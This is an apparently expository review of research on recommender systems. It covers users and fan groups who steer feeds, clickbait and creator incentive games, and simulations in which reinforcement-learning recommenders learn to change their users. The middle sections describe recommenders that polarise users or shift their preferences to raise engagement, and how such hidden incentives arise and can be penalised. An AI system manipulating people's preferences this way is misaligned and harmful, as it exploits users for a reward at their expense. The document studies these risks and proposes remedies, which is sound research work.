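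Suppose a user would get 3 points of enjoyment from a cat video, but expects that watching it will replace five of tomorrow's videos, worth 2 points each, with cat videos worth 1. The user would gain 3 points now and lose 5 tomorrow, so they scroll past, and the log records no interest in a video they wanted to see. If the same user believed that only likes counted, they would watch the video to the end without liking it. The user's taste is the same in both cases, but a platform that didn't know what the user believed would draw opposite conclusions about it.

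This also complicates A/B tests. A new ranking may collect more likes because people prefer its choices, or because they dislike them and are trying to correct it. People's clicks can also change when only their beliefs about the software have changed, so a change in clicks is weaker evidence of a preference shift than it first seemed.

When Cen and colleagues asked participants whether they change their behavior on real platforms to influence their recommendations, about 47% described doing so. That figure is imprecise, because ChatGPT classified the answers in ten sessions and the share varied with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. Some participants browse privately to keep a passing interest out of their profile, and some keep several YouTube accounts. One gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated, because they loved punk and wanted more of it.

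### How far can a user push?

In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) used automated accounts to test how well such efforts work on TikTok's mobile app. To show an interest in cooking, fitness or sports betting, each main account watched every video on that topic among 200 recommendations and skipped the rest. The researchers then copied each main account's history to several new accounts, so that accounts with the same past could behave differently.

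Some copies skipped everything. Others watched the videos on the topic and then marked them "Not Interested", an option that TikTok puts in the share menu or behind a long press. Both methods reduced the number of videos on the topic in the feed, and marking usually worked better. After another 200 videos, some copies started watching the topic again without marking it, and in many cases the topic came to dominate their feeds. This happened more often with cooking and fitness than with betting.

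Such a relapse isn't necessarily a fault, because someone who watches every cooking video may want cooking back. But a person trying to avoid fitness videos that make them unhappy may still watch them when they appear. Their earlier refusals are better evidence of what they want than their later viewing.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Steer the Black-Box?*, measured how far software agents can get a recommender to bring up particular items without seeing how it works. The agents used a language model to choose which recommendations to click. The tests used recommendation models running on public data about films and toys, not a live service. In 20 rounds, 26 agents brought up between 4% and 27% of the target films, depending on the model. In a 200-round test, the share levelled off at about 55%.

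The agents could overturn an established interest after about nine rounds, but obscure items were harder to reach, and they found only 6.8% of the film noir titles in 20 rounds. The plateau at 55% may partly be a limit of the agents, although Zhou and colleagues treat it as a limit of the recommender. On all five models, 100 agents clicking at random found more films in 20 rounds than the 26 trained agents, though they needed more clicks.

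### Fans who work together

One person's clicks mostly affect that person's feed, but a group can change what strangers see because the platform trains its model on the group's data. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) studied fans who each add the same song by a little-known artist to one of their playlists. The researchers used a model that the streaming service Deezer had deployed to suggest songs to continue a playlist, and trained it on playlists made by Spotify users.

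Where the fans put the song strongly affects whether the model recommends it. The model learns which songs tend to follow which and recommends only the best few matches. If the fans scatter their song at random, it may be a weak match everywhere and never be recommended. If each fan puts it directly after the rarest song in the playlist, it has little competition, and a single insertion may be enough to get it recommended. This works partly because nearly half of the tracks in the data appear only once.

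Baumann and Mendler-Dünner measured amplification, which is the share of other playlists that receive the song as a recommendation, divided by the share of playlists the fans changed. Multiplying the two numbers back together shows how many playlists the song reached:

| Playlists changed | Amplification | Reached, after the rarest song | Reached, random position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 22.8 | 0.46% | 0% |
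| 0.1% | 16.4 | 1.6% | 0.34% |
| 0.2% | 10.7 | 2.1% | 0.86% |

Amplification peaked at about 25, and the song received 40 times as many recommendations as an average song that appeared equally often in the training data. About 200 cooperating fans would get the song recommended for roughly one playlist in 220, which could matter a lot to a new artist but is a small part of the whole service.

Other listeners lost little. Even when the fans controlled more than 3% of the playlists, fewer than 15% of the song's recommendations displaced one that the listener would have found relevant. The fans need to know which songs are rare, but they can estimate this from public streaming counts. Using those counts instead of the platform's own data, a group controlling 1% of playlists achieved over 85% of the full effect.

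Because this test was offline, it shows a change in exposure but not whether anyone would play the song. A live platform could also detect the pattern and filter it out. The method isn't limited to struggling artists, and Baumann and Mendler-Dünner warn that popular artists, or individuals who control many playlists, could use it too.

### Quality and clickbait in a small game

A platform can recommend only what somebody has made. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz, 2023) describes a hypothetical all-powerful recommender that could assign each creator to the content that would serve users best. Real creators have their own skills, costs and interests, and each sees only a small part of the audience, so a platform has to influence them through rewards. Publishers and political parties said Facebook's 2018 formula influenced them in this way. Theorists use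 game theory to work out the effects of such rewards.

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, analyse a game in which creators choose how much quality (*q*) and how much clickbait (*b*) to put into a post. In a simple version,

$$score = q + b, \qquad cost = q + \gamma b, \qquad benefit = 1 + q - b$$

A post's score is the engagement it would get. The creator bears the cost, and γ, which is always below 1, is the cost of clickbait relative to quality. The user receives the benefit, which is 1 for a post made with no effort, and ignores any post whose benefit is below zero. The platform shows the highest-scoring post that the user would accept, and that post's creator earns 1.

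Suppose a unit of quality costs a creator 1 and a unit of clickbait costs 0.1. A creator who makes no effort scores 0. A rival can win with a score of 1 by adding one unit of clickbait, but this lowers the user's benefit from 1 to 0, and more clickbait without more quality would drive the user away. To beat the rival, the first creator has to add quality as well as clickbait. Adding 0.3 of quality and 1.3 of clickbait, for example, scores 1.6 and costs 0.43, and the user's benefit is still 0. Quality and clickbait rise together because quality makes users tolerate more clickbait. Immorlica and colleagues prove that this pattern holds whenever users are alike and clickbait costs something.

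They look for an equilibrium, a situation in which no creator can gain by changing strategy alone. Here the creators have to vary their choices at random, because a rival could narrowly beat any predictable one. With two creators, the equilibrium gives these averages for the post the user sees:

| How the platform ranks | Quality | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| By engagement, clickbait free | 0.67 | 0 |
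| By engagement, clickbait half as costly as quality | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| At random | 0 | 1 |
| By quality | 0.67 | 1.67 |

Immorlica and colleagues prove that ranking by engagement leaves users worse off than ranking at random, for any number of creators, provided that users are alike and would get some benefit from a post made with no effort. Under random ranking, creators make no effort but also add no clickbait. When users differ, engagement ranking can do better than random ranking.

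The table also shows that average quality falls when clickbait takes more effort to produce, because creators put more of their effort into clickbait and have less left for quality. Immorlica and colleagues infer that publishing the formula might raise quality, since creators would no longer waste effort working out how to game it. But in this example users are slightly better off when clickbait takes more effort, even though quality is lower, so a case for publishing the formula would need to show that it benefits users overall.

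Ranking by engagement may be a poor choice even for an owner who cares only about engagement. If users differ enough in how much clickbait they tolerate, creators can each target a narrow group and put little effort into their content, so ranking by quality can bring more engagement. Ranking by quality is difficult, however, because platforms cannot observe quality directly.

The model assumes that users can judge a post before opening it. Real clickbait works largely because they can't, so the model may understate how much clickbait users will tolerate. Immorlica and colleagues looked for the predicted link between quality and clickbait in survey data from 1,730 Twitter users, measuring quality by a tweet's likes and clickbait by its apparent anger. The correlation was 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. These correlations are weak support for the prediction,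 especially since anger may attract likes without any improvement in quality.

### Paying creators to spread out

A reward that measured quality perfectly could still send too many creators to the same audience. Yao, Li and colleagues show this in *Rethinking Incentives in Recommender Systems* (2023) with a game about popular and niche topics. Suppose there are 10 creators and 20 users. Eleven users want football, and the other nine each want a different subject. Each creator covers one subject and could cover any of them equally well, and each user pays attention only to the top recommendation.

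If the platform pays by exposure and all ten creators choose football, each reaches 1.1 users on average. A creator who moved to a niche subject would reach only one, so nobody moves, and the nine users who want other subjects get nothing they want. If each creator covered a different one of the ten subjects, all 20 users would be served. Competition wastes 45% of the possible benefit, and the loss approaches half as the example is scaled up.

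Yao and colleagues prove that the problem affects a wide class of rewards, including payment by exposure and payment by engagement. Under these rewards, a creator who matches the user better never earns less than one who matches worse, and total payments never fall when a creator's match improves. Any such reward leads every creator in this game to the popular topic. With many creators and users who look at the top *K* items, the loss is at least 1/(*K* + 1) of the best possible total, or about 9% for ten items.

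Their alternative lets total payments fall when too many creators crowd into a topic. It ranks creators by how well they match a user, from the best score σ₁ to the worst σₙ, and pays the creator in position *i*

$$reward_i = \sum_{k=i}^{n} f_k\,(\sigma_k - \sigma_{k+1})$$

with σₙ₊₁ set to 0 and weights *f* that never increase down the list. A creator's reward depends on the creators ranked below, so Yao and colleagues call this a backward rewarding mechanism. When only the top position matters, *f*₁ is 1 and the others are 0, and the best creator earns the difference between the top two scores.

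In the football game, two equally good football creators would both earn nothing from football fans. One of them could move to a subject with no creator and earn 1. Creators keep moving until each subject has one creator, and all 20 users get what they want.

More generally, Yao and colleagues set each weight equal to the attention users give to that position. They prove that when one creator changes strategy, the change in that creator's income, after costs, equals the change in total welfare (users' benefit minus creators' costs). A creator who increases their own income after costs therefore also increases total welfare. Creators can still get stuck at an equilibrium where no single creator can improve welfare but several changing strategy together could. Yao and colleagues prove that at least one equilibrium has the highest possible welfare. In the football game, they prove that every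 equilibrium does, but they do not prove this for all games.

The proof assumes that the platform knows exactly how well each item suits each user and that the number of creators is fixed. But two excellent football commentators who earn nothing because they are equally good would probably leave, and the audience would lose both.

*How Bad is Top-K Recommendation under Competing Content Creators?* (2023) proves that, when creators compete for engagement and learn reasonably well from experience, users lose at most a small fraction of the possible benefit. The fraction depends on how many items the platform offers and how random users' choices are, so ordinary ranking may do tolerably well if people see enough options. But *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) proves that, when all creators can use an imperfect generative AI model, no fixed payment for content above a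 threshold of value can restore the intended mix of content. This result does not rule out other kinds of payment, such as rewards that depend on competitors.

### What platforms have tried

There is much less evidence from live platforms than there is theory. In *User Welfare Optimization in Recommender Systems with Competing Content Creators*, Yao, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested a related method on a large short-video platform. It gives more weight to users whom current recommendations serve poorly, so that creators gain more by making something for them. The platform can apply the weights to its recommendations or to creators' pay, and does not have to tell creators what to make.

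In the three-week live test, engagement and content diversity both rose by statistically significant amounts. This is encouraging, but creators had little time to notice the new reward and change what they made, so some of the gain may have come from showing existing videos to different people. The test also measured engagement, which in the clickbait game can rise while users' benefit falls.

BuzzFeed and the European parties described changing what they produced, but there was no comparison group. An experiment that changed the rewards of randomly chosen creators for a year and recorded what all the creators produced would provide much of the missing evidence, provided the two groups did not compete for the same audience.

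### Tuning a formula on old behaviour

A company that chooses new weights from old logs relies on behaviour that the old weights encouraged. Suppose each user likes ten posts a day and enjoys eight of them. The company concludes that likes are a good sign of enjoyment and gives them more weight. Each user then adds five likes a day to steer their feed, and creators get another five by begging. Likes have doubled, but the share that reflects enjoyment has fallen from 80% to 40%. The company could easily mistake the higher total for success.

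Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, propose judging each kind of user response by how well it shows that the user values something, how hard it is for producers to manipulate, and how accurately the platform can predict it. They find that users do best when the formula favours responses that are good signs of value and easy to predict, while producers as a group do better when it favours good signs of value that are hard to manipulate. Using data on about 70 million links shared on Facebook, they calculated that the best weights for users would also reduce misinformation. That estimate comes from past behaviour, so it cannot show how publishers would adapt if Facebook used the weights.

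Strategic users can also improve a platform's results. In *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, Cen, Ilyas and Madry (2023) prove that this can happen when the algorithm is fixed and the users' interests are close enough to the platform's. The listener who gives a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hate misinforms the platform about that song but correctly signals that they want punk. The thumbs-up helps if the model learns more about the genre than about the song. Cen, Ilyas and Madry also suggest giving people better ways to say what they want, such as a choice of algorithms or direct feedback, so that they have less reason to disguise it in their clicks.

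Platforms could measure how much users change their behavior to influence their recommendations. They could tell a random group of users that nothing they do for the next hour will affect their recommendations, keep that promise, and compare the group's clicks with everyone else's. If the group watched many more videos of a kind that other users skip, that would mean the others were skipping them to influence their recommendations, not because they were bored.

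## Simulated recommenders that learn to change their users

A recommender with a long horizon can increase its reward from a user by getting better at finding what they like, or by changing what they like into something easier to supply, which is called a preference shift. Researchers have studied preference shifts with simulated users, partly because a simulation lets them see preferences directly, while a platform can only estimate them. The simulations are convincing evidence that learning software will exploit a way of changing people if one exists, but much weaker evidence that real people can be changed in the ways the simulations assume.

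### Why changing someone can pay

Suppose a recommender can show a user one of two kinds of video. Kind A gets 0.6 points of engagement a day. Kind B gets 0.3 a day for the first three days, then 0.9 a day because the user has come to like it.

| Days counted | Total from A | Total from B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 7.2 |

A recommender that counts four days of reward does best by showing A, and one that counts ten days does best by showing B. The reward formula only adds up engagement, but changing the user raises the total.

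More generally, suppose that changing the user takes *k* days at a reward of *c* a day and then brings *h* a day, while leaving them alone brings *m*. If *h* is greater than *m*, the change pays when the horizon *H* is long enough:

$$H > \frac{k(h-c)}{h-m}$$

With the numbers above, the right-hand side is 3 × 0.6 / 0.3, or 6 days. If the user came to like B only slightly more than A, so that B yielded a reward of 0.61 a day, the change would still increase the total reward, but only after 93 days.

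Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove a similar result in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Their user can have either of two sets of preferences, and the recommender can permanently switch the user from one to the other. If the switched user brings a higher average reward in the long run, every optimal policy makes the switch when the horizon is long enough, however much reward is lost at first.

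The arithmetic is the same whether B is opera or conspiracy theories. It doesn't show that a real recommender would find the plan, since the software would have to continue through three days of poor results and then link the later gain to them. The YouTube system described earlier counted only 4 to 10 hours of reward, too short for this example, but Spotify's 60 days would be long enough.

### Incentives that a training method can reveal

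Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) show in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that keeping the horizon short does not always prevent a recommender from learning to change its users. They call an incentive hidden if some behaviour would raise a program's score but the program learns as if it would not. A recommender with a short horizon has a hidden incentive to change its users, and a change in the training method can reveal it.

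In one of their tests, a program repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on both its current choice and its previous one. Defecting always increases the current reward by half a point and reduces the next one by a full point. A program that maximizes only its current reward should therefore always defect, just as a myopic recommender should always show A.

Ordinary myopic programs almost never cooperated. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a program and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many of the programs now learned to cooperate. Each copy was still myopic, but the selection favoured copies whose earlier actions had set them up for good rewards.

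Another kind of learner cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, although it counted only the current round's reward and there was no selection between copies. It tended to repeat its last choice, so most of its data came from cooperating after cooperating, which earns 0, or defecting after defecting, which earns −0.5. This made cooperation look better for the current round than it was.

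Engineers also optimise recommenders implicitly when they choose which models to deploy, as Carvalho (2021) points out in *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem*. If a company keeps whichever version has the most active users after a month, its whole development process optimises over a horizon of at least a month, even if each version's reward counts only the next click.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service. Its recommender was a small neural network that tried to predict which article a user would click and was scored on its accuracy. They programmed the users so that seeing a type of article always made them more interested in it, and so that their interest in the top article affected how likely they were to return. The researchers stress that some drift was therefore certain with any training method.

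Population-based training increased the drift. Users' interests moved further and the mix of users changed sooner, while accuracy also rose faster. A more accurate recommender would change these users more in any case, because it shows them more of what they already click. But among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, those with population-based training changed their users more than equally accurate ones without it. Below 60%, they changed their users less, which suggests that only fairly capable recommenders could exploit the incentive.

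### A recommender that polarises people first

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, give a test for whether a recommender exploits its influence on users' preferences. They compare the policy it learned with the policy the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences. If the two policies would ever make different recommendations in the same situation, the recommender is engaging in user tampering. The test is easy to apply in a simulation but hard to apply to a live platform, because nobody can retrain the software on people whose preferences never respond to recommendations.

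Their simulated service recommends 30 articles to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns 1 point per click. Each user has a separate click probability for each type of source. A "strong left" user, for example, starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking either of the other types. The researchers assumed that seeing articles from the opposing side makes users more likely to click articles from their own side, up to a maximum probability of 75%. They based this assumption on a 2018 experiment in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarisation.

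The software's only inputs were counts of recommendations and clicks. With left-wing users, it learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the session identifying their politics, mostly by showing them left-wing and centrist articles. In the second quarter it showed them mainly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked but which made them more partisan. For the rest of the session it showed them left-wing articles. It did the reverse with right-wing users. In this model, opposing articles did not affect centrists, and the software simply showed them centrist ones. The same three phases appeared with users whose starting preferences had not been included in training.

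Changing a user increases clicks only if each article has a large enough effect. Suppose the recommender already knows that someone is on the strong left, and that each right-wing article raises their chance of clicking left-wing ones by 10% of its current value. Seven right-wing articles would raise that chance from 40% to the 75% limit. A session of 30 recommendations would then yield about 18 clicks, compared with 12 from showing only left-wing articles. But if each article raised the chance by only 2% of its current value, showing even one right-wing article would reduce the total. The break-even increase for a session of this length is about 2.6% per article.

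Even in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, tampering earned only modestly more reward than a crude rule that recommended at random for ten rounds and then stayed with the most successful source. They find this worrying, because the software kept converging on the polarising policy although a fairly harmless one was nearly as good. But an owner who wanted to avoid tampering would have given up little reward in this case.

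### Users who adjust to what they are offered

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulates users who adapt more gradually. Each user's preferences are a direction on a circle, and users engage most with items that point the same way. They form expectations about what the recommender will show them and shift their preferences towards ones that those items would satisfy more easily, while still giving some weight to what they like now. The idea comes from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own tastes.

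The researchers made users' choices less random in two regions of the circle, so a recommender could get more engagement from people there. All the users started near 130 degrees. A recommender trained for long-term engagement drove them strongly into one region and scored 7.49 points in total. A myopic recommender pulled them in the same direction less strongly and scored 5.71.

The researchers also scored the same items by the users' original preferences. By that measure, the long-horizon recommender's choices were worth −0.08 points and the myopic recommender's were worth 1.99. The higher engagement came from users whose preferences had changed and who were looking at items they would not have liked before.

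Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which a long-horizon recommender would manipulate people. Without the two regions where users behave more predictably, the recommender would have had less to gain from changing their preferences.

### Retention as the reward in a small society

Carvalho studied how rewarding retention affects a group rather than one person. The users form a network, and each plays a prisoner's dilemma with every neighbour. Two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors earn nothing. A defector who meets a cooperator earns 2, and the cooperator loses 1. Players tend to copy more successful neighbours. Someone connected to a defector may ask the recommender for a new partner, and the number of these requests is a proxy for use of the service.

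Carvalho trained some recommenders to maximise requests and others to maximise cooperation. The table shows the average number of requests and the final share of cooperators under the best recommender trained for each goal.

| Players | Requests ignored | Trained for requests | Trained for cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48 requests, 8% cooperate | 50 requests, 15% cooperate | 27 requests, 64% cooperate |
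| 30 | 304 requests, 0% cooperate | 577 requests, 51% cooperate | 482 requests, 74% cooperate |
| 100 | 3,262 requests, 0.3% cooperate | 5,050 requests, 3% cooperate | 1,971 requests, 89% cooperate |

Rewarding requests always produced less cooperation than rewarding cooperation itself, but the gap varied widely. With 30 players, the recommender rewarded for requests suggested cooperators 90% of the time, and half the group ended up cooperating. The simulation stopped once everyone behaved the same way, so the recommender earned the most reward by keeping behavior mixed, which required cooperators. When Carvalho moved this recommender to a network of 100 players, it did poorly at retention, receiving only 1,859 requests, far fewer than if it had ignored them all. Yet 89% of the players cooperated, which the reward was not meant to encourage.

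These players have no tastes to change, so the simulation is about behaviour rather than lasting preferences. It also assumes that only players with a bad neighbour ask for recommendations, which gives the recommender an incentive to keep them dissatisfied, as Carvalho acknowledges. Real users also come back because they enjoyed themselves, and a model that included this might show much less conflict between retention and cooperation.

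### Are real people this pliable?

The main objection to these simulations is that their users change far more easily than the people in field experiments. Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that seeing the other side's articles makes people more partisan. But in the 2020 Facebook experiment on like-minded sources, people saw more from the other side for three months, and none of the eight attitude measures changed detectably. In the news simulation, interest in a topic rises every time it appears, so simulated users can't get bored of it. A recommender can exploit these responses only if real people have them too.

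Defenders of the simulations can reply that nobody had trained the feeds in those experiments to change people. The experiments also measured political attitudes, which may be unusually hard to shift. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, suggest that political beliefs are fairly stable because people hear arguments from many directions. A taste for cooking videos has fewer influences keeping it stable. And in the 2023 experiment on X, people who switched on the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative accounts, which changed what they would see even after they switched it off.

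Small effects can also be enough if the horizon is long. In the user-tampering example, an effect of about 0.25% per article would make up for the loss from the first opposing article over 300 recommendations, whereas over 30 the effect would have to be 2.6%. An effect of 0.25% would raise a click rate from 40% to 40.1%, and detecting it would take roughly 4 million recommendations in each of two groups. Most academics can't run an experiment that large, but a large platform makes many more recommendations than that in a day. The 0.25% figure assumes that the effect lasts. If it wore off within a week, or if friends and other apps reversed it, a longer horizon would not help.

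The objection therefore seems strong against the claim that today's recommenders are polarising people to win clicks later. It is weaker against the general argument, particularly for tastes in entertainment and for companies that reward their recommenders for months of use. A company could test the general argument by giving one random group a long-horizon recommender and another a myopic one, then showing both groups the same unranked feed for a few weeks. Differences in what they chose from that feed would be evidence of a preference shift, especially if the first group had become easier to please.

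### Taking away the incentive

In the example of A and B, a horizon of less than six days removes the reason to change the user. But a shorter horizon rules out only slow ways of influencing people, and it brings back some quick ones. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which increases reward only over a short horizon. A shorter horizon also reduces reward, since the myopic recommender in the 2022 simulation earned 24% less engagement than the long-horizon one.

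Carroll and colleagues proposed in 2022 to keep the long horizon and penalise changes that nobody has judged to be safe. Their objective adds up how well each item suits three versions of the user:

$$r(u_t) + \nu_1\, r(u_0) + \nu_2\, r(u_t^{random})$$

Here *r*(*u*) is the engagement the item would get from someone with preferences *u*. The first term uses the user's current preferences, the second uses their initial preferences, and the third uses the preferences they would have developed with a random feed. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set how much the second and third terms count.

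Suppose that both weights are 1 and that a random feed would have left the user's tastes unchanged. Showing A then earns 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6, or 1.8 a day. Showing B earns only 0.9 + 0.3 + 0.3, or 1.5 a day, even after the user has come to like it, so A earns more in total over any horizon. This would still be true if B were opera and the user were delighted to have discovered it.

In the simulation, this penalty raised the long-horizon recommender's score, measured by users' initial preferences, from −0.08 to 6.21. Its engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28. The researchers describe this 30% loss as slight, but companies run tests on millions of people to gain a tenth of a percent. Compared with the myopic recommender, the loss was only about 8%, so the penalty would look like a smaller sacrifice to a company that had not yet adopted a long horizon.

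A real company would also have to estimate preferences it cannot see. The researchers trained a model on simulated logs of what people saw and chose, then used it to predict how a new recommender would change their preferences. The model ranked the penalised and unpenalised recommenders in the right order, but it gave the unpenalised one a combined score of 8.91 instead of the true 6.33, which made the more manipulative system look better than it was.

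Farquhar and colleagues instead give the recommender no credit for reward that it gains by changing the user. They illustrate this with a robot fetching an ice cream. The short route is worth 10 points, but a person is standing in the way. The long route is worth 1, because the ice cream melts. An ordinary learner pushes the person into the river and takes the short route. Their method calculates the reward as if the person were still on the path whatever the robot does, so pushing gains nothing and the robot goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the robot will use the short route and has no reason to rescue them.

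For a recommender, this path-specific objective counts the clicks each recommendation would have received if the user's preferences had developed as they would under some default policy. With A as the default, B stays at 0.3 clicks a day, which gives it 3.0 over ten days, compared with 6.0 for A.

The researchers tried three versions in the news simulation by Krueger and colleagues. All three reduced the drift in users' interests with hardly any loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to the training time. Krueger and colleagues had proposed moving each program to a different set of users at every step, so that it can't benefit from its own influence, but in the same simulation this eventually led to more drift. A good deal of drift remained with the path-specific objective, and some occurred even with random recommendations, because the simulated users come to like whatever they see.

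Removing the incentive to change users is therefore enough only if people are stable, meaning that a recommender without that incentive will do them little harm. Farquhar and colleagues give a case where this condition fails. The content that someone finds most interesting today may also radicalise them, and a recommender with no incentive to radicalise anyone would still show it.

The method also needs an estimate of what the user would have wanted if the recommender had behaved differently. Experiments alone cannot provide this estimate beyond a single step, so the designer has to rely on a model of the user. Kasirzadeh and Evans add that a recommender that measures its success against a fixed model of someone's tastes would serve them badly if they became interested in politics for reasons of their own.

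### Whose preferences count?

Asking people whether they are happy with their feed does not solve the problem. By the tenth day, the user who now likes B would say yes. A reward based on survey answers can rise because the feed has improved or because the person answering has changed.

In 2024 Carroll and colleagues described a user called Bob who does not want to see conspiracy theories. The first one he sees is worth −100 points to him, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each one after that is worth 100. A recommender that maximises the total of Bob's satisfaction at each step will convert him if there are more than two steps. Most people would call that manipulation, but the same numbers could describe someone who hates their first exercise class and is later glad they went. The numbers don't distinguish the two cases, so the designer has to make a moral judgement about which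 changes are legitimate.

The researchers compared eight possible objectives and found a serious problem with each:

| Whose judgement counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| The user at each moment | Changing the user can pay |
| The user at the end | Objections from earlier on count for nothing |
| The user at the start | The user cannot usefully change their mind |
| The user as they would have become without the system | The system cannot help them improve on that, and may still influence them |
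| The user at each moment, with no influence on preferences allowed | Often the system can do nothing |
| The user at the next step only | Clickbait can still pay |
| A version of the user that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every version the user could become, none of whom may end up worse off than without the system | Often the system can do nothing |

Even a system judged by the user's starting preferences can still have a reason to change them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that served his original ambition would push him into poetry, changing his preferences in the process, and keep him there even though he was miserable.

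Carroll and colleagues devised the last objective in the table, which allows influence only when every version of the person would accept it. A maths tutor might pass this test. In Bob's case it rules out showing any conspiracy theories, but it would also rule out the exercise class, because the person who hated exercise would object. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any objective can block all bad influence without also blocking some good influence. They take some comfort in the fact that people manage, without a theory, to help friends whose wishes change.

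All eight objectives assume a designer who is trying to serve the user. An owner who mainly wants engagement does not need to choose among them, because recommenders trained by reinforcement learning to maximise engagement already use something close to the first objective.

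## When retraining on a reacting population settles down

Many owners keep retraining their recommenders on recent logs without any plan to change users. But if people react to each new model, the cycle might never settle. In 2020 Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt worked out conditions under which it does, in a theory they called performative prediction. A prediction is performative if making it changes what happens, as when a traffic app predicts a clear road and drivers fill it.

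### The conditions for convergence

Let θ stand for a model's settings and *z* for a piece of data, such as one user's response to a recommendation. The distribution map *D*(θ) gives the data that the population would produce if the platform deployed θ. The loss ℓ(*z*; θ) measures how badly the settings do on that data, so a reward formula with a minus sign in front is a loss. Retraining picks the settings that would have done best on the latest data:

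$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; E_{z \sim D(\theta_t)}\left[\ell(z; \theta)\right]$$

The outcome depends on three numbers:

- The sensitivity ε limits how strongly people react. If the settings change by one unit, the distribution of the data moves by at most ε. The distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that data points would have to move to turn one into the other.
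- The smoothness β limits how much the slope of the loss changes when the data or the settings move by one unit.
- The strong convexity γ is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards. A high γ means a steep-sided bowl, whose lowest point is hard to shift.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) restates the theorem that if ε is less than γ/β, repeated retraining converges to a single point, wherever it starts.

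To see why, take two models whose settings differ by *d*. The data they produce differ by at most ε*d*, so the slopes of the average losses on those data differ by at most βε*d*. Because the loss curves upwards by at least γ, this difference can move its lowest point by at most βε*d*/γ. One round of retraining therefore turns a gap of *d* into a gap of at most (εβ/γ)*d*. If εβ/γ is below 1, the gap shrinks every round, and all starting points lead to the same settings.

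### Stable and optimal are different

Suppose a platform promotes a certain kind of video with strength θ, and users' mean response is 1 + εθ. The loss is −θ*z* + θ²/2, so the platform gains by pushing what people respond to, but pushing harder becomes increasingly costly. Both β and γ are 1 here, so the theorem applies if ε is below 1. For any given response *z*, the loss is lowest when θ equals *z*. Each retraining therefore sets the new push equal to the last mean response:

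$$\theta_{t+1} = 1 + \varepsilon\theta_t$$

When ε is 0.25, the push goes from 0 to 1, 1.25 and 1.31, and settles at 1/(1 − ε), or about 1.33. This point is performatively stable, meaning that retraining on the data the model produces gives the same model.

A designer who counted the system's own influence would put the response into the loss before minimising it:

$$-\theta(1 + \varepsilon\theta) + \frac{\theta^2}{2}$$

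This loss is lowest at the performatively optimal point, 1/(1 − 2ε), or 2, where it is −1, compared with −0.89 at the stable point. The designer pushes harder than the current response justifies because pushing raises the response. A recommender that plans to change its users' preferences has the same incentive.

Neither the stable point nor the optimum is necessarily good for users, because the theorem concerns only the loss the owner wrote down. If users would be happiest with a push of 1, the stable point is a third higher than they want and the optimum is twice as high.

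With an ε of 1.5, the push goes from 0 to 1, 2.5, 4.75 and 8.1 over successive retrainings and keeps growing. If the platform caps the push at 10, it reaches 10 and stays there. That is also a stable point, because retraining at the cap gives 10 again.

Stability can be bad for the owner too. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, point out that stable points can be far from optimal, and Farina and Perdomo note that some even maximise the loss. The example becomes such a case if people respond to these videos only because the platform pushes them, so that the mean response is 0.75θ. A platform that starts with a push of 4 gets a response of 3 and a loss of −4. On that data a push of 3 looks better, with a loss of −4.5. But when the platform deploys it, the response drops to 2.25 and the loss is −2.25. Retraining continues towards a push of 0 and a loss of 0, the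 worst result possible, although every step looked like an improvement on the latest data.

### Strong reactions and sudden ones

When people react more strongly than the theorem allows, better software may not help find a stable point. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that finding even an approximate one is then, in general, as hard as finding an equilibrium in an arbitrary game, and no efficient method is known for that. This is true even of the loss in the example, if the model has many settings instead of one. The problem is already this hard when εβ/γ is only slightly above 1.

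An owner could try to return below the limit by penalising large settings, which raises γ. If the loss term for pushing were θ² instead of θ²/2, retraining with an ε of 1.5 would settle at θ = 2. But the system would then minimise a different loss, and Anagnostides and colleagues warn that a penalty strong enough to ensure convergence may remove the desirable stable points.

Sudden reactions can leave retraining with no stable point. Suppose everyone responds with 1 if the model's prediction of their response, θ, is 0.5 or less, and with 0 if it is higher. Retraining then alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Farina and Perdomo describe a real jump of this kind in Wisconsin, where schools help pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. As a result, pupils just below the cutoff are much more likely to graduate than pupils just above it.

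A tiny change in the weights can swap two posts at any position in a ranked feed, so any one user's response may change abruptly. Across millions of users, only a few will have two posts almost tied at any moment, so the average response may still change smoothly.

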